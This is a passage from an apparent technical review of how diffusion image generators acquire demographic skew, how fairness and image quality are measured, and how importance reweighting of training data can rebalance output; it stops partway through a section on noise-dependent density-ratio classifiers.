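# Training-level methods for changing the demographic mix of diffusion image generators

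## How diffusion models acquire a demographic skew

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most widely used open generators, including the Stable Diffusion series, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains. A prompt like "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the person's gender, skin tone or age, and the generator tends to produce the same ones repeatedly. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Their classifier labelled 76.4% of the images male. Women hold 48% of science jobs in the United States, but only 1% to 18% of the pictured scientists were women, depending on the version.

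Demographic skew is a model's tendency to show some groups far more often than others when the prompt names no group. An attribute is a perceived property of the person shown, such as gender, race, skin tone or age, which researchers divide into categories. A generated person can't report their own identity, so a classifier or human viewer assigns the category from appearance alone and sometimes gets it wrong.

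Several research groups have tried to change the demographic mix through training instead of editing the user's prompt. What they can train depends on how the generator works.

### From noise to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model on captioned images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 these came from the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B, a collection scraped from the web. Training takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

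x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step t increases, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A low t gives a slightly grainy picture, and the last step, commonly the thousandth, gives pure static. A neural network predicts the noise ε from x_t, the step number t and the caption y. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖². To generate an image, the program starts with fresh static and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts. The procedure that schedules these subtractions is called the sampler. Modern samplers need a few dozen steps, while the original ones needed a thousand.

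The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that guide image generation. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained separately to match pictures with captions. In older Stable Diffusion versions, the noise predictor is a U-Net, a network that passes the image through progressively narrower layers and then wider ones, taking in the prompt's vectors at several levels. Researchers call the features at the narrowest layer the h-space. An autoencoder compresses images before the noising starts, so the U-Net works on a small grid of numbers. The autoencoder then expands the finished grid into pixels.

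Left alone, such a model follows prompts loosely. Classifier-free guidance tightens the match. During training the developers blank out some of the captions, so that the network can also predict noise with no prompt at all. At each generation step the sampler then asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale, which the user can set. At w = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses w = 7.5 by default.

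Fine-tuning means training a finished model further toward a new goal. Fine-tuning every weight of a U-Net takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to reduce this. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. A 768 × 768 matrix W holds 589,824 numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. The correction can be stored in a small separate file or permanently added to W.

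### What the captions leave open

All debiasing methods are meant to change P(a | y), the probability that an image shows category a given the prompt y. Researchers estimate it by generating many images for y, sorting them with an attribute classifier and calculating each category's share. The target distribution is the set of shares a method should produce, for example 50% women and 50% men.

The training error above has no term for a. It is smallest when the images generated for a caption follow the distribution of the training images with that caption. Nearly all the training images captioned "a female doctor" show women, so the model learns how "female" changes an image. The caption "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, so the model reproduces whatever mix of doctors appeared with that caption in training.

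The demographic mix a model learns for a prompt can be more lopsided than the dataset as a whole. Suppose a collection holds 100 photos of doctors, 30 of them women, and that caption writers mention gender for 20 of the women but only 5 of the men. Among the 75 photos captioned just "doctor", 10 show women. Given the prompt "doctor", a model that matched those 75 photos would draw women about 13% of the time, although women make up 30% of the collection.

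Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this pattern in Stable Diffusion's real training data. In their sample, captions stated gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images overall, 40% where the caption stated a gender and 10% where it did not. Women made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated.

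Overall counts therefore miss much of the problem, because a model trained on equal numbers of men and women could still generate mostly male engineers. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 200 million detected people in an earlier, smaller LAION collection. The overall gap was modest, with about 42% men and 35% women, but the associations with caption words were much stronger. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their overall share predicts, and people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with them about three times as often. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight generators, supports this reading with evidence from generated images. The demographic mix shifted with the sentiment of the prompt, which a shortage of some groups in the data would not produce on its own.

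### Copying the data or exaggerating it

A model amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. Gupta and Brown used workforce statistics as their baseline, but this comparison cannot show whether a model amplifies bias, because the web images it trains on may not match the workforce.

Seshadri and colleagues compared generated images with training images. For each occupation they computed |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, and averaged the result over 62 occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57 points. The figure fell to 8.66 when they excluded captions that state a gender, and to 6.76 when they instead chose the captions most similar in wording to their prompts. Doing both reduced it to 4.35, so about two thirds of the apparent amplification came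 from differences between the prompts and the training captions.

The newer audit of LAION-400M supports the same conclusion. Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and tested how well the share of women in LAION-400M images with a given word predicts the share of women in the output for that word. A linear fit accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation. Both models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so the comparison assumes that the two datasets are similar. The data contained too few examples of non-white people with each concept to support a conclusion about race.

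Some of the remaining skew arises after training. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and clothing photos, with no text input and no guidance. On the faces, the frequency of clear-cut attributes shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points between the training data and the output. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it shifted by at least 3.25 points, and the result depended on the classifier's threshold. These were small models trained on tidy datasets, very different from Stable Diffusion, but the result suggests that text conditioning and guidance may contribute to the skew.

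Guidance could plausibly amplify a demographic skew. In the idealised account, it samples images in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^w, which raises any difference in how well images match the prompt to the power w. If a model draws men and women equally often with an empty prompt, and its pictures of men match the prompt "doctor" 1.2 times as well, men make up 55% of the doctors at w = 1. At w = 7.5, the factor of 1.2 becomes 3.9 and men make up 80%. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly.

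In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of guidance scale on 33 occupations. They split a model's distance from the target into model bias, which is present at a reference scale, and guidance bias, which is the change when the user moves to another scale. On FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs' 2025 generator, the share of women for an occupation moved by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the most and least favourable scales. It moved even more, by 19.3 points, on a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already fine-tuned for fairness at scale 7.5, so a balanced result at one scale can be lost at another.

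On FLUX.2, stronger guidance enlarged the majority in 96.2% of the test cases for occupations where most US workers are men, but in 39.6% of those where most are women. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the empty prompt, whose images skew female. Guidance subtracts the empty prompt's prediction, which pushes the result toward men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt toward men, the gap between the two groups of occupations shrank. This may partly explain why *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that generators tend to show a higher proportion of men than the workforce has.

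Even the number of sampling steps affects the skew. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" with anywhere from 6 to 250 steps, and the share of portraits that fit the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. As steps increased, the skew kept growing well after image quality had stopped improving. They suspect that coarse steps introduce numerical errors that divert some images from the most common path. In small models that they trained themselves, output was less skewed than the training data at a low guidance scale and more skewed at a high one, with the same weights. A measured skew for Stable Diffusion therefore applies to the model at particular sampler settings.

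### Where training can intervene

Researchers disagree about which component the skew comes from. *LightFair* (2025) measured it in both the text vectors and the images, and concluded that the text encoder introduces it and the noise predictor enlarges it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites evidence that particular dimensions of the h-space produce skew independently, and argues that correcting only the encoder or only the noise predictor leaves the two mismatched. Both explanations call for some caution, because each paper proposes a fix for the components it identifies as the source. Both could easily be right, since CLIP and the U-Net learned from similar web data.

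Training can act at four points, shown here beside the common alternative of rewriting the prompt.

| Point of intervention | What training does | Base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data weights (importance reweighting) | Gives training examples unequal weight, so that a skewed dataset stands in for a balanced one | Changed |
| Model weights | Fine-tunes the generator with a loss that compares the category mix of a batch of images with the target distribution | Changed |
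| Prompt tokens (inclusive tokens) | Learns vectors, one set per category, that the system appends to the prompt | Untouched |
| Feature predictor (distribution guidance) | Learns to read the category from the h-space, then steers a whole batch toward the target distribution | Untouched |
| Prompt rewriting | Needs no training of the generator; a program adds words such as "female" before generation | Untouched |

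LoRA is a borderline case because the original matrices stay frozen and an operator can remove the correction. But while the correction is active, every image comes from altered weights, so a LoRA fine-tune belongs with the methods that change the model. Papers disagree on how to classify distribution guidance. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, class it as training-based because its predictor has to be trained, whereas the Stay Fair paper groups it apart from the methods that update the model's parameters. The more practical question is whether the base weights change, because such a change affects every prompt, including prompts about landscapes, while tokens and predictors can be switched off.

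Prompt rewriting needs few resources and works on commercial systems whose weights outsiders can't access, but a word like "female" also affects other attributes in the image. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight recent generators with prompts that named only an occupation, then with prompts that added one attribute. Adding the attribute increased the skew in the remaining ones. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair. Learned tokens also extend the prompt, but they are vectors fitted to images of a category and need not correspond to any word.

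### Two tests for side effects

A method that moves P(a | "a photo of a doctor") toward the target can easily change the demographic mix for other prompts too, because neighbouring prompts share vectors and weights. Two tests detect when this does harm.

One test is whether the method preserves explicit attributes, which are those stated in the prompt. "A female doctor" should produce a woman every time, before and after debiasing. Ordinary models can do this well. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Open-Sora, a video generator, on four occupations with 200 gender-specific clips for each, and the people shown consistently matched the stated gender. So on such prompts, a debiasing method may do little to improve accuracy and could reduce it substantially.

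The other test is whether the method preserves historical context. "The signers of the US Declaration of Independence" contains no word for gender or race, but the subject determines both, and an all-male picture is accurate. A prompt is underspecified only if it neither states an attribute nor implies it through a named person, place or period, so this one is not underspecified. A method that checks only for missing gender words would treat the signers like the doctor and aim for half women.

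### The models behind the experiments

Most experiments with these four families used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, all from 2022. The skew has not steadily decreased in newer versions. Gupta and Brown found 77.0% male images with version 1.5, 81.0% with its successor SDXL and 70.1% with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. However, they ran all three models at 512 by 512 pixels, and SDXL was built for 1024 by 1024, which may have affected its result.

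Newer diffusion models have changed more in architecture than in demographic skew. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the compressed image into patches and processes them together with the text. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes FLUX.1-dev as a diffusion transformer with two text encoders, CLIP and the language model T5. These transformers keep the same width from layer to layer, so they have no narrowest point and therefore no ready-made h-space for a predictor to use as input.

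Later systems such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use a large language model to interpret the prompt before generating the image. Park and colleagues found stronger skew in four generators of this type than in four with CLIP or T5 encoders, and Qwen-Image scored worst. *BiasIG* reports fairer baselines in recent models, so it is unclear whether skew is growing or shrinking, and the answer probably depends on which models and prompts are tested. Part of the skew that Park and colleagues measured came from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the text vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no system prompt, so experiments on it could not show whether a debiasing method works in a model that has one.

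## How demographic balance and image quality are measured

Debiasing experiments measure the demographic mix of the generated images and whether the images are still good pictures of what the prompt asked for. To measure the mix, papers use an attribute classifier to estimate the share of images in each category, so the classifier's errors affect the results. Papers convert these shares into a score in different ways, so a score of 0.2 can mean near balance in one paper and severe skew in another.

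### Three scores for balance

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, average the differences between categories. If the K categories have shares f₁ to f_K, their score for one prompt is

gap = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} |f_i − f_j|

The gap is the average absolute difference in share across all pairs of categories. With two gender categories there is only one pair, so if 45 of 60 images show men and 15 show women, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If four racial categories have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, three of the six pairs differ by 0.60 and the other three don't differ, so the gap is 0.30.

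Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, use the fairness discrepancy, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Kristy Choi and colleagues:

FD = ‖p̄ − E[y]‖₂

Here y is the classifier's list of probabilities for one image, such as 0.9 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman". E[y] is the average of these lists over all the images, and p̄ is the uniform distribution. The score is the straight-line distance between E[y] and p̄. For example, an average of 0.75 and 0.25 gives √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35.

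Averaging a classifier's probabilities can give a very different result from counting its labels. Suppose a classifier gives every image a 60% probability of showing a man. Counting labels gives 100% men and a gap of 1.0, but the fairness discrepancy, which averages the probabilities, is only 0.14. A classifier with low confidence can make a skewed model look almost balanced, which is why the definition assumes a highly accurate one.

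The third score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one distribution lies from another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, report it under the name "distribution discrepancy". Measured from the uniform distribution, it is

D = Σ_k f_k · ln(K · f_k)

with an empty category contributing zero. A 75/25 split gives 0.13. One of the baselines in the ITI-GEN paper scores 0.693 on moustaches, which is ln 2, the highest value this formula can give for two categories, so the paper's scores fit this version with natural logarithms.

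The table applies the three formulas to invented mixes, assuming the classifier always gives one category a probability of 1. The last three columns give the highest possible score, which a model reaches by generating images from only one category.

| Score | 75/25 | 70/10/10/10 | 50/50/0/0 | Maximum, K = 2 | Maximum, K = 4 | Maximum, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise gap | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
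| Fairness discrepancy | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| KL divergence | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |

All three scores rank models in the same order when there are two categories, but they can disagree when there are more. With four groups, a model that never generates two of them scores worse than a 70/10/10/10 model on the pairwise gap and much worse on KL divergence, but slightly better on the fairness discrepancy. KL divergence is therefore the better choice when the main concern is groups disappearing altogether.

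Near balance, KL divergence grows with the square of the imbalance. Moving from a 60/40 split to a 51/49 split therefore cuts the score a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the gap between the groups shrinks only tenfold, from 20 percentage points to 2.

### Ceilings and sampling floors

The pairwise gap for K categories has a maximum of 2/K. A model that draws only one category has a difference of 1 in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs and 0 in the rest, which averages to 2/K. Shen and colleagues report that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.67 on gender, 0.42 on four racial categories and 0.21 on the eight combinations of gender and race. These scores are not directly comparable because their maximums are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The model is at 67% of the maximum on gender and 84% on each of the others. The maximums are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

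KL divergence is distorted in the opposite direction, because its maximum, ln K, rises with the number of categories, K. In the ITI-GEN experiments, Stable Diffusion scored 0.882 for combinations of two yes-or-no attributes, 1.187 for three and 1.406 for four. As percentages of the maximum, these scores fall from 64% to 57% to 51%.

Even a perfectly balanced model will also usually have a gap above zero, because 60 people drawn independently will rarely include exactly 30 men and 30 women, and any departure in either direction counts as bias. For gender, the expected gap is roughly √(2/(πN)) for N images, or about 0.10 for the 60 images per prompt that Shen and colleagues used. It is about 0.06 for their 80 images in four racial categories and about 0.03 for 160 images in eight groups. These figures are again calculated here from the sample sizes, not taken from the paper. Averaging over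 the 50 test occupations doesn't lower them, because absolute differences can't cancel out.

The floor, which is the average score a perfectly balanced model would get by chance, matters most when a model is close to balance. With 60 images, a model that draws men 55% of the time scores about 0.13 on average, only slightly above the floor of 0.10. The floor can't simply be subtracted from every score, because chance adds little to a large skew. A model that draws men 60% of the time has a true gap of 0.20 and an expected score of about 0.21. The best eight-group score that Shen and colleagues report is 0.06, which is closer to balance than it first appears. With the 10,000 images per method that Parihar and colleagues generated, the floor on the pairwise gap would be below 0.01.

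Some methods can score below the floor set by random sampling, because they assign categories by quota. ITI-GEN learns separate prompt tokens for each category and generates equal numbers of images with each set. In an experiment with 200 images per prompt, its KL score for pale skin was 0, while 200 independent draws from a balanced model would score about 0.0025 on average. The score of 0 therefore shows that the classifier assigned the right number of images to each category, not that the generator itself has become balanced. A user who wants only one image still needs a program to choose the category.

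### What averages hide

The measured balance also depends on how researchers average. If a model draws only men as chief executives and only women as nurses, pooling equal numbers of both images gives a 50/50 split, even though each prompt has the largest possible gap. Shen and colleagues avoid this mistake by scoring each prompt first and then averaging the scores.

Their experiment on age shows how an average across occupations can hide errors that cancel out. The target was 25% old people for every occupation. The unmodified model averaged 20.2%, close to the target, but it generated only old people as senators, and the standard deviation across occupations was 26.3 percentage points. After training toward the target, the average was 24.8% and the standard deviation was 9.1 points, so most of the improvement was in the spread.

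An average of absolute gaps can hide a few failures. A mean of 0.23 could come from 50 occupations that all score 0.23, or from 45 at 0.15 and five at 0.95. In the second case, the method has left five occupations almost unchanged. Shen and colleagues report the standard deviation across prompts, which distinguishes these cases, and plot every test occupation, which shows the difference more clearly.

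Averaging over attributes can also hide imbalance in how they combine. When Parihar and colleagues balance gender and race together, the unguided model's fairness discrepancy is 0.256, the mean of its separate scores of 0.178 and 0.334. The joint score is also the mean for the other two pairs of attributes they test. Such a score would be zero for a set made up half of Black men and half of white women. A supplementary experiment scores the combinations separately, but at least one of its values can't come from the stated formula, because it is 1.444 and no two distributions can be more than √2 (about 1.414) apart. The supplement may have used a different distance, so its scores shouldn't be compared with those in the main text.

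### Prompts that call for no balance

All three scores compare the category shares with a uniform target, regardless of the prompt. Given "a photo of a female doctor", a model that draws 100 women gets a gap of 1.0, the worst possible score, while a model that ignores the word "female" and draws 50 women and 50 men gets a perfect 0. The same problem can arise without a gendered word, as in a prompt for the signers of the Declaration of Independence, who were all men. Including such prompts in a test set would make a model that gets them right look more biased, but leaving them out would hide a method's errors on them.

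Setting a different target for each prompt would solve part of this problem. The fairness discrepancy can use any target distribution in place of p̄, and Parihar and colleagues use it with targets of 80% men and of 90% Black faces. The pairwise gap is unsuitable because a model that exactly meets a 75/25 target still scores 0.5, so Shen and colleagues report the share of old people in their age experiment instead. KL divergence works for mixed targets but becomes infinite if the target for a category is zero and a single image falls into it. Prompts that specify an attribute therefore need a plain accuracy rate, and prompts about historical events need a separate score for factual accuracy. Someone also has to decide the right mix for each prompt, since it can't be calculated from a formula.

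### Realism and the reference set

The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares a set of generated images with a reference set of real ones. A program passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises the resulting features of each set by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. With g for generated and r for reference, the distance is

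FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^{1/2})

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. FID compares whole sets, so it responds to who is in the pictures as well as to how realistic they look. If the reference photos are half women and the generated ones nearly all men, part of the distance comes from that difference.

Parihar and colleagues' results show that FID depends on the makeup of the reference set. They measured FID against celebrity photos balanced on the attribute under test. The same unguided model scored 54.59 when the photos were balanced on gender, 60.01 on race and 75.21 on eyeglasses. In the supplement, it scored 49.45 against the original, unbalanced collection. A debiasing method can improve its FID against a balanced reference set just by changing the mix of its images, so the improvement is not independent evidence of better image quality.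 The supplement has somewhat stronger evidence, because the paper's method also scored better than the unguided model against the unbalanced photos.

FID values from different papers are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured 67.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. Kim and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on CLIP-guided debiasing, measured 259.36 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 against 10,000 photos from FairFace, a face dataset with race, gender and age labels. Their figure is probably high partly because they calculated FID separately for each profession, with only 100 generated images. FID runs high in small samples because 100 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of about 2,000 features. Changing the prompt from "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person" to "a photo of a {profession}" also raised their own method's FID from 226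 to 304.

A method can have the best fairness and FID scores in a comparison and still produce images that people would reject. Parihar and colleagues tested several baselines, including latent editing, which pushes every image's internal features in a fixed direction. On gender, latent editing had the best fairness discrepancy, 0.001, and the best FID, 37.40, but the researchers found visible artefacts and "collapsed" results when they looked at the images. They inspected images from 20 random starting points, and the method was a competitor to their own, so this is weak evidence about how often the failure occurs.

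### Matching the prompt and the original image

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, provides a second kind of quality score. CLIP-T is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt, and it should fall if a debiased "electrician" no longer looks like one. In Shen and colleagues' main comparison, the averages lie between 0.35 and 0.39, while individual images within each method vary by about 0.05, so small differences between methods mean little. CLIP learned from web data, and if it associates "chief executive" with men, it may score a picture of a female chief executive slightly lower for reasons unrelated to quality.

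CLIP-T is even less informative when a method optimises a similar quantity. Kim and colleagues' method adjusts the prompt's vectors during generation, partly to increase the CLIP similarity between the emerging image and the original prompt. Adding this term to the objective raised CLIP-T from 28.68 to 30.13 (similarity multiplied by 100), a largely expected result. Shen and colleagues also use CLIP in their training loss, but they evaluate with a different, larger CLIP model, which reduces the problem.

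CLIP-I compares each image with the one the original model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. It is the cosine similarity between the two images' CLIP vectors. A similar score, usually called DINO, uses vectors from the DINO vision network, which is trained on images without captions. Both scores help detect unwanted changes, such as a new background or a missing stethoscope.

Both scores also fall when the person changes, which for many images is the aim of the method. If the original model draws 90 men in 100 images and the target is 50, at least 40 images have to show a woman instead. An unmodified model scores a perfect 1. Shen and colleagues note that two rival methods stayed closer to the original images but removed much less bias, and they argue that some visual change is essential for showing more people from minority groups. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of methods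 on gender, Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites some of the generator's weights directly, had the highest CLIP-I, 87.94. It also had the worst gender balance, 0.90 on a scale where lower is better, slightly worse than the unmodified model's 0.85.

High similarity together with good balance can be a warning sign. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the U-Net, the gender gap was 0.22 and CLIP-I was 0.90, compared with 0.23 and 0.77 when they fine-tuned only the text encoder. The U-Net version scored better on both measures, but some of its images had changed just enough to alter the classifier's label while still looking like the original gender to a person, and skin texture had deteriorated. Shen and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or prompt tokens.

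A fairer comparison would separate the images that had to change from those that did not. Shen and colleagues make a similar distinction in training, where their loss strongly penalises changes to an image that already belongs to its assigned category and penalises changes to other images much less, especially around the face. But their published CLIP-I and DINO scores average over all images. Reporting the scores only for people whose category stayed the same would measure unintended changes more directly.

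Comparisons also depend on the strength of the intervention. Parihar and colleagues' method has an adjustable guidance strength, and raising it improved balance but worsened FID. A single row in a results table therefore shows the trade-off at one strength, and a method can appear to preserve image quality only because it was tested at a weak setting. Parihar and colleagues compared their method with a version that assigns a category to each image in advance, and found that theirs had a better trade-off at every strength they tried. Such a comparison is more informative than one between two rows measured at different levels of balance.

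### A recent evaluation in detail

Kim and colleagues (2026) largely follow the evaluation protocol of *LightFair* (2025). They tested six professions (artist, chief executive, doctor, nurse, taxi driver and teacher) with 100 images each, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. FairFace's classifier assigned gender and one of three racial categories. The repeated runs show how stable the averages are, but not how the method would perform on other professions, for which the paper offers example images. The main experiments use one guidance scale, 7.5, so they would not detect the shifts between scales seen in the Stay Fair experiments.

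The protocol does add one useful measurement. Alongside Bias-O, which measures imbalance in category frequencies, it includes Bias-Q, which measures the difference in image quality between groups. Kim and colleagues calculate Bias-Q from CLIP-T. A model could draw equal numbers of men and women but make the women less recognisable as doctors, and a frequency score would not show this difference. Bias-Q is noisy when a group is rare, though. If only seven of 100 images of chief executives show women, the average quality for women is calculated from just those seven images.

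Other details weaken the comparison. Kim and colleagues exclude images without a detectable face from the fairness scores, so a method that sometimes ruins faces may not get a worse balance score. They also define FD inconsistently, as a discrepancy between attribute distributions in the main text and as a feature distance between each image and its unmodified counterpart in the supplement. The unmodified model should score zero under the supplement's definition, but the paper gives it 0.54 on gender, so the published numbers fit only the main text's definition. The supplement also lists identical baseline scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the alternative prompt and for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including an FID of 275.13. At least one set is probably a copying error, which makes the improvements over those baselines hard to trust.

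Kim and colleagues report no human ratings. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used human evaluation only to help label attributes that CLIP might get wrong. Asking people which category they perceive would catch images that a classifier mislabels. Asking them separately whether the picture looks natural and fits the prompt would catch failures like those of latent editing, which the automated scores did not detect.

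## Reweighting skewed training data

OpenAI accidentally worsened the demographic skew in the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. From hundreds of millions of captioned internet images, it removed those that its classifiers flagged as violent or sexual. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, this reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. These figures only approximate the change in the images, because OpenAI counted words in captions rather than people in images.

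To see how filtering affected generated images, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, on the full dataset and another on the filtered dataset. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original photos may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have flagged women too readily. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

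OpenAI corrected the shift by giving each remaining image a weight, a number that multiplies the image's error during training. These weights are separate from the network's own, which training adjusts. Suppose a filter reduces a collection of 100 cat photos and 100 dog photos to 50 cats and 25 dogs. Doubling the error on each dog photo has the same effect as showing it twice, so the model again learns equally from cats and dogs. With weights on the real data, one of the two words was 1% rarer than in the unfiltered captions and the other was 1% more common. OpenAI lists the words in an order that conflicts with its earlier figures, so it isn't clear which word was rarer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it with these weights, the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where the company had noticed the problem.

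OpenAI aimed only to undo the effect of its own filters. The unfiltered model already produced more images of male chief executives than female ones, and the company left that skew for later work. Correcting it requires comparing the training data with a dataset that has the desired mix, instead of with the original unfiltered data.

### A classifier that supplies the weights

The general technique is importance reweighting. If p_bias(x) is the probability density of image x in the skewed data and p_ref(x) its density in balanced data, the correct weight is the density ratio

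w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)

Nobody can calculate either density for a photograph. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, estimated the ratio with a classifier instead. (This is the 2020 conference paper behind the fairness discrepancy.) Their method needs a small reference set that has the desired mix. The classifier sees equal numbers of images from the reference set and the skewed set and estimates c(x), the probability that image x came from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier gives c(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_bias(x)], so

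w(x) = c(x) / [1 − c(x)]

For example, a skewed set might contain 9,000 portraits of women and 1,000 of men, while the reference set is half women and half men and differs in no other way. Men make up 50% of the reference images and 10% of the skewed ones, so the classifier should give a man's portrait a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833 of coming from the reference set. Its weight is 0.833 / 0.167 = 5. For a woman's portrait, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 and the weight is 0.556. The weights then total 5,000 for each group.

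The method needs no gender labels, because the classifier is trained only to predict which set each image came from. OpenAI used the same formula with its unfiltered collection as the reference, so an image with a 0.8 probability of coming from that collection received a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features. A stronger one might have learned the filters' exact rule and given every remaining image the same weight, since all of them had passed the filters.

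Reweighting only changes how much existing images count in training. If the skewed set has no photos of elderly female engineers, reweighting can't add them, which is why Choi and colleagues assume that every kind of image in the reference distribution can also occur in the skewed one.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They built skewed sets that were 90% or 80% women and reference sets that were half women, with 10% to 100% as many images as the skewed set. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Compared with training on all the images equally, weighting reduced the fairness discrepancy by an average of 49.3% for the 90% set and 23.9% for the 80% set, but image quality fell slightly. In one batch of 100 faces from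 the 90% experiment, the attribute classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men.

A BigGAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the skewed images clearly helped. Weighting them outperformed simpler methods less consistently. Choi and colleagues also trained a generator with labels marking which set each image came from, then used the reference label to generate images. Weighting beat this method by 25.0% on the 90% set, but by only 4.4% when the sets differed in both gender and hair colour.

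### From weights to a denoising loss

The same weights fit into the training of a diffusion model. For a clean image x₀, let ℓ(x₀) be the usual squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over noise levels and random noise. The goal is a low average error over balanced data, but most of the available images come from the skewed set. Multiplying and dividing by p_bias turns one average into the other:

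E_{x₀∼ref}[ℓ(x₀)] = ∫ p_ref(x₀) ℓ(x₀) dx₀

= ∫ p_bias(x₀) · [p_ref(x₀) / p_bias(x₀)] · ℓ(x₀) dx₀

= E_{x₀∼bias}[w(x₀) ℓ(x₀)]

The program draws an image from the skewed set, adds noise, calculates the prediction error as usual and multiplies it by the image's weight. With exact weights and enough images, the network would learn the same distribution as from balanced data.

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) reports that estimated weights were far from exact. One experiment used 40,000 skewed portraits, 80% of them of women, and 5,000 reference portraits. If the sets had differed only in gender, the weights should have been 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. But the classifier gave more than 75% of the skewed portraits a weight below 0.01, so these images had almost no effect on training, which relied mainly on the small reference set.

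Such a classifier is overconfident. Density ratios are hard to estimate from small samples of two distributions that lie far apart, and a photograph has so many pixel values that a classifier can easily find details that separate 5,000 images from 40,000 others. Choi and colleagues had found their own classifier close to the theoretical optimum: its loss on the 90% set was 0.605, and the optimum was 0.591. But they reported that comparison for a reference set as large as the skewed set, which is the easiest case and the one where reweighting is least needed.

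### Letting the ratio depend on the noise

Noise makes the ratio easier to estimate because it hides the details that identify individual images and brings the two distributions closer together. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a classifier d(x_t, t) on noisy images, telling it the noise level. It gives a separate ratio for every level:

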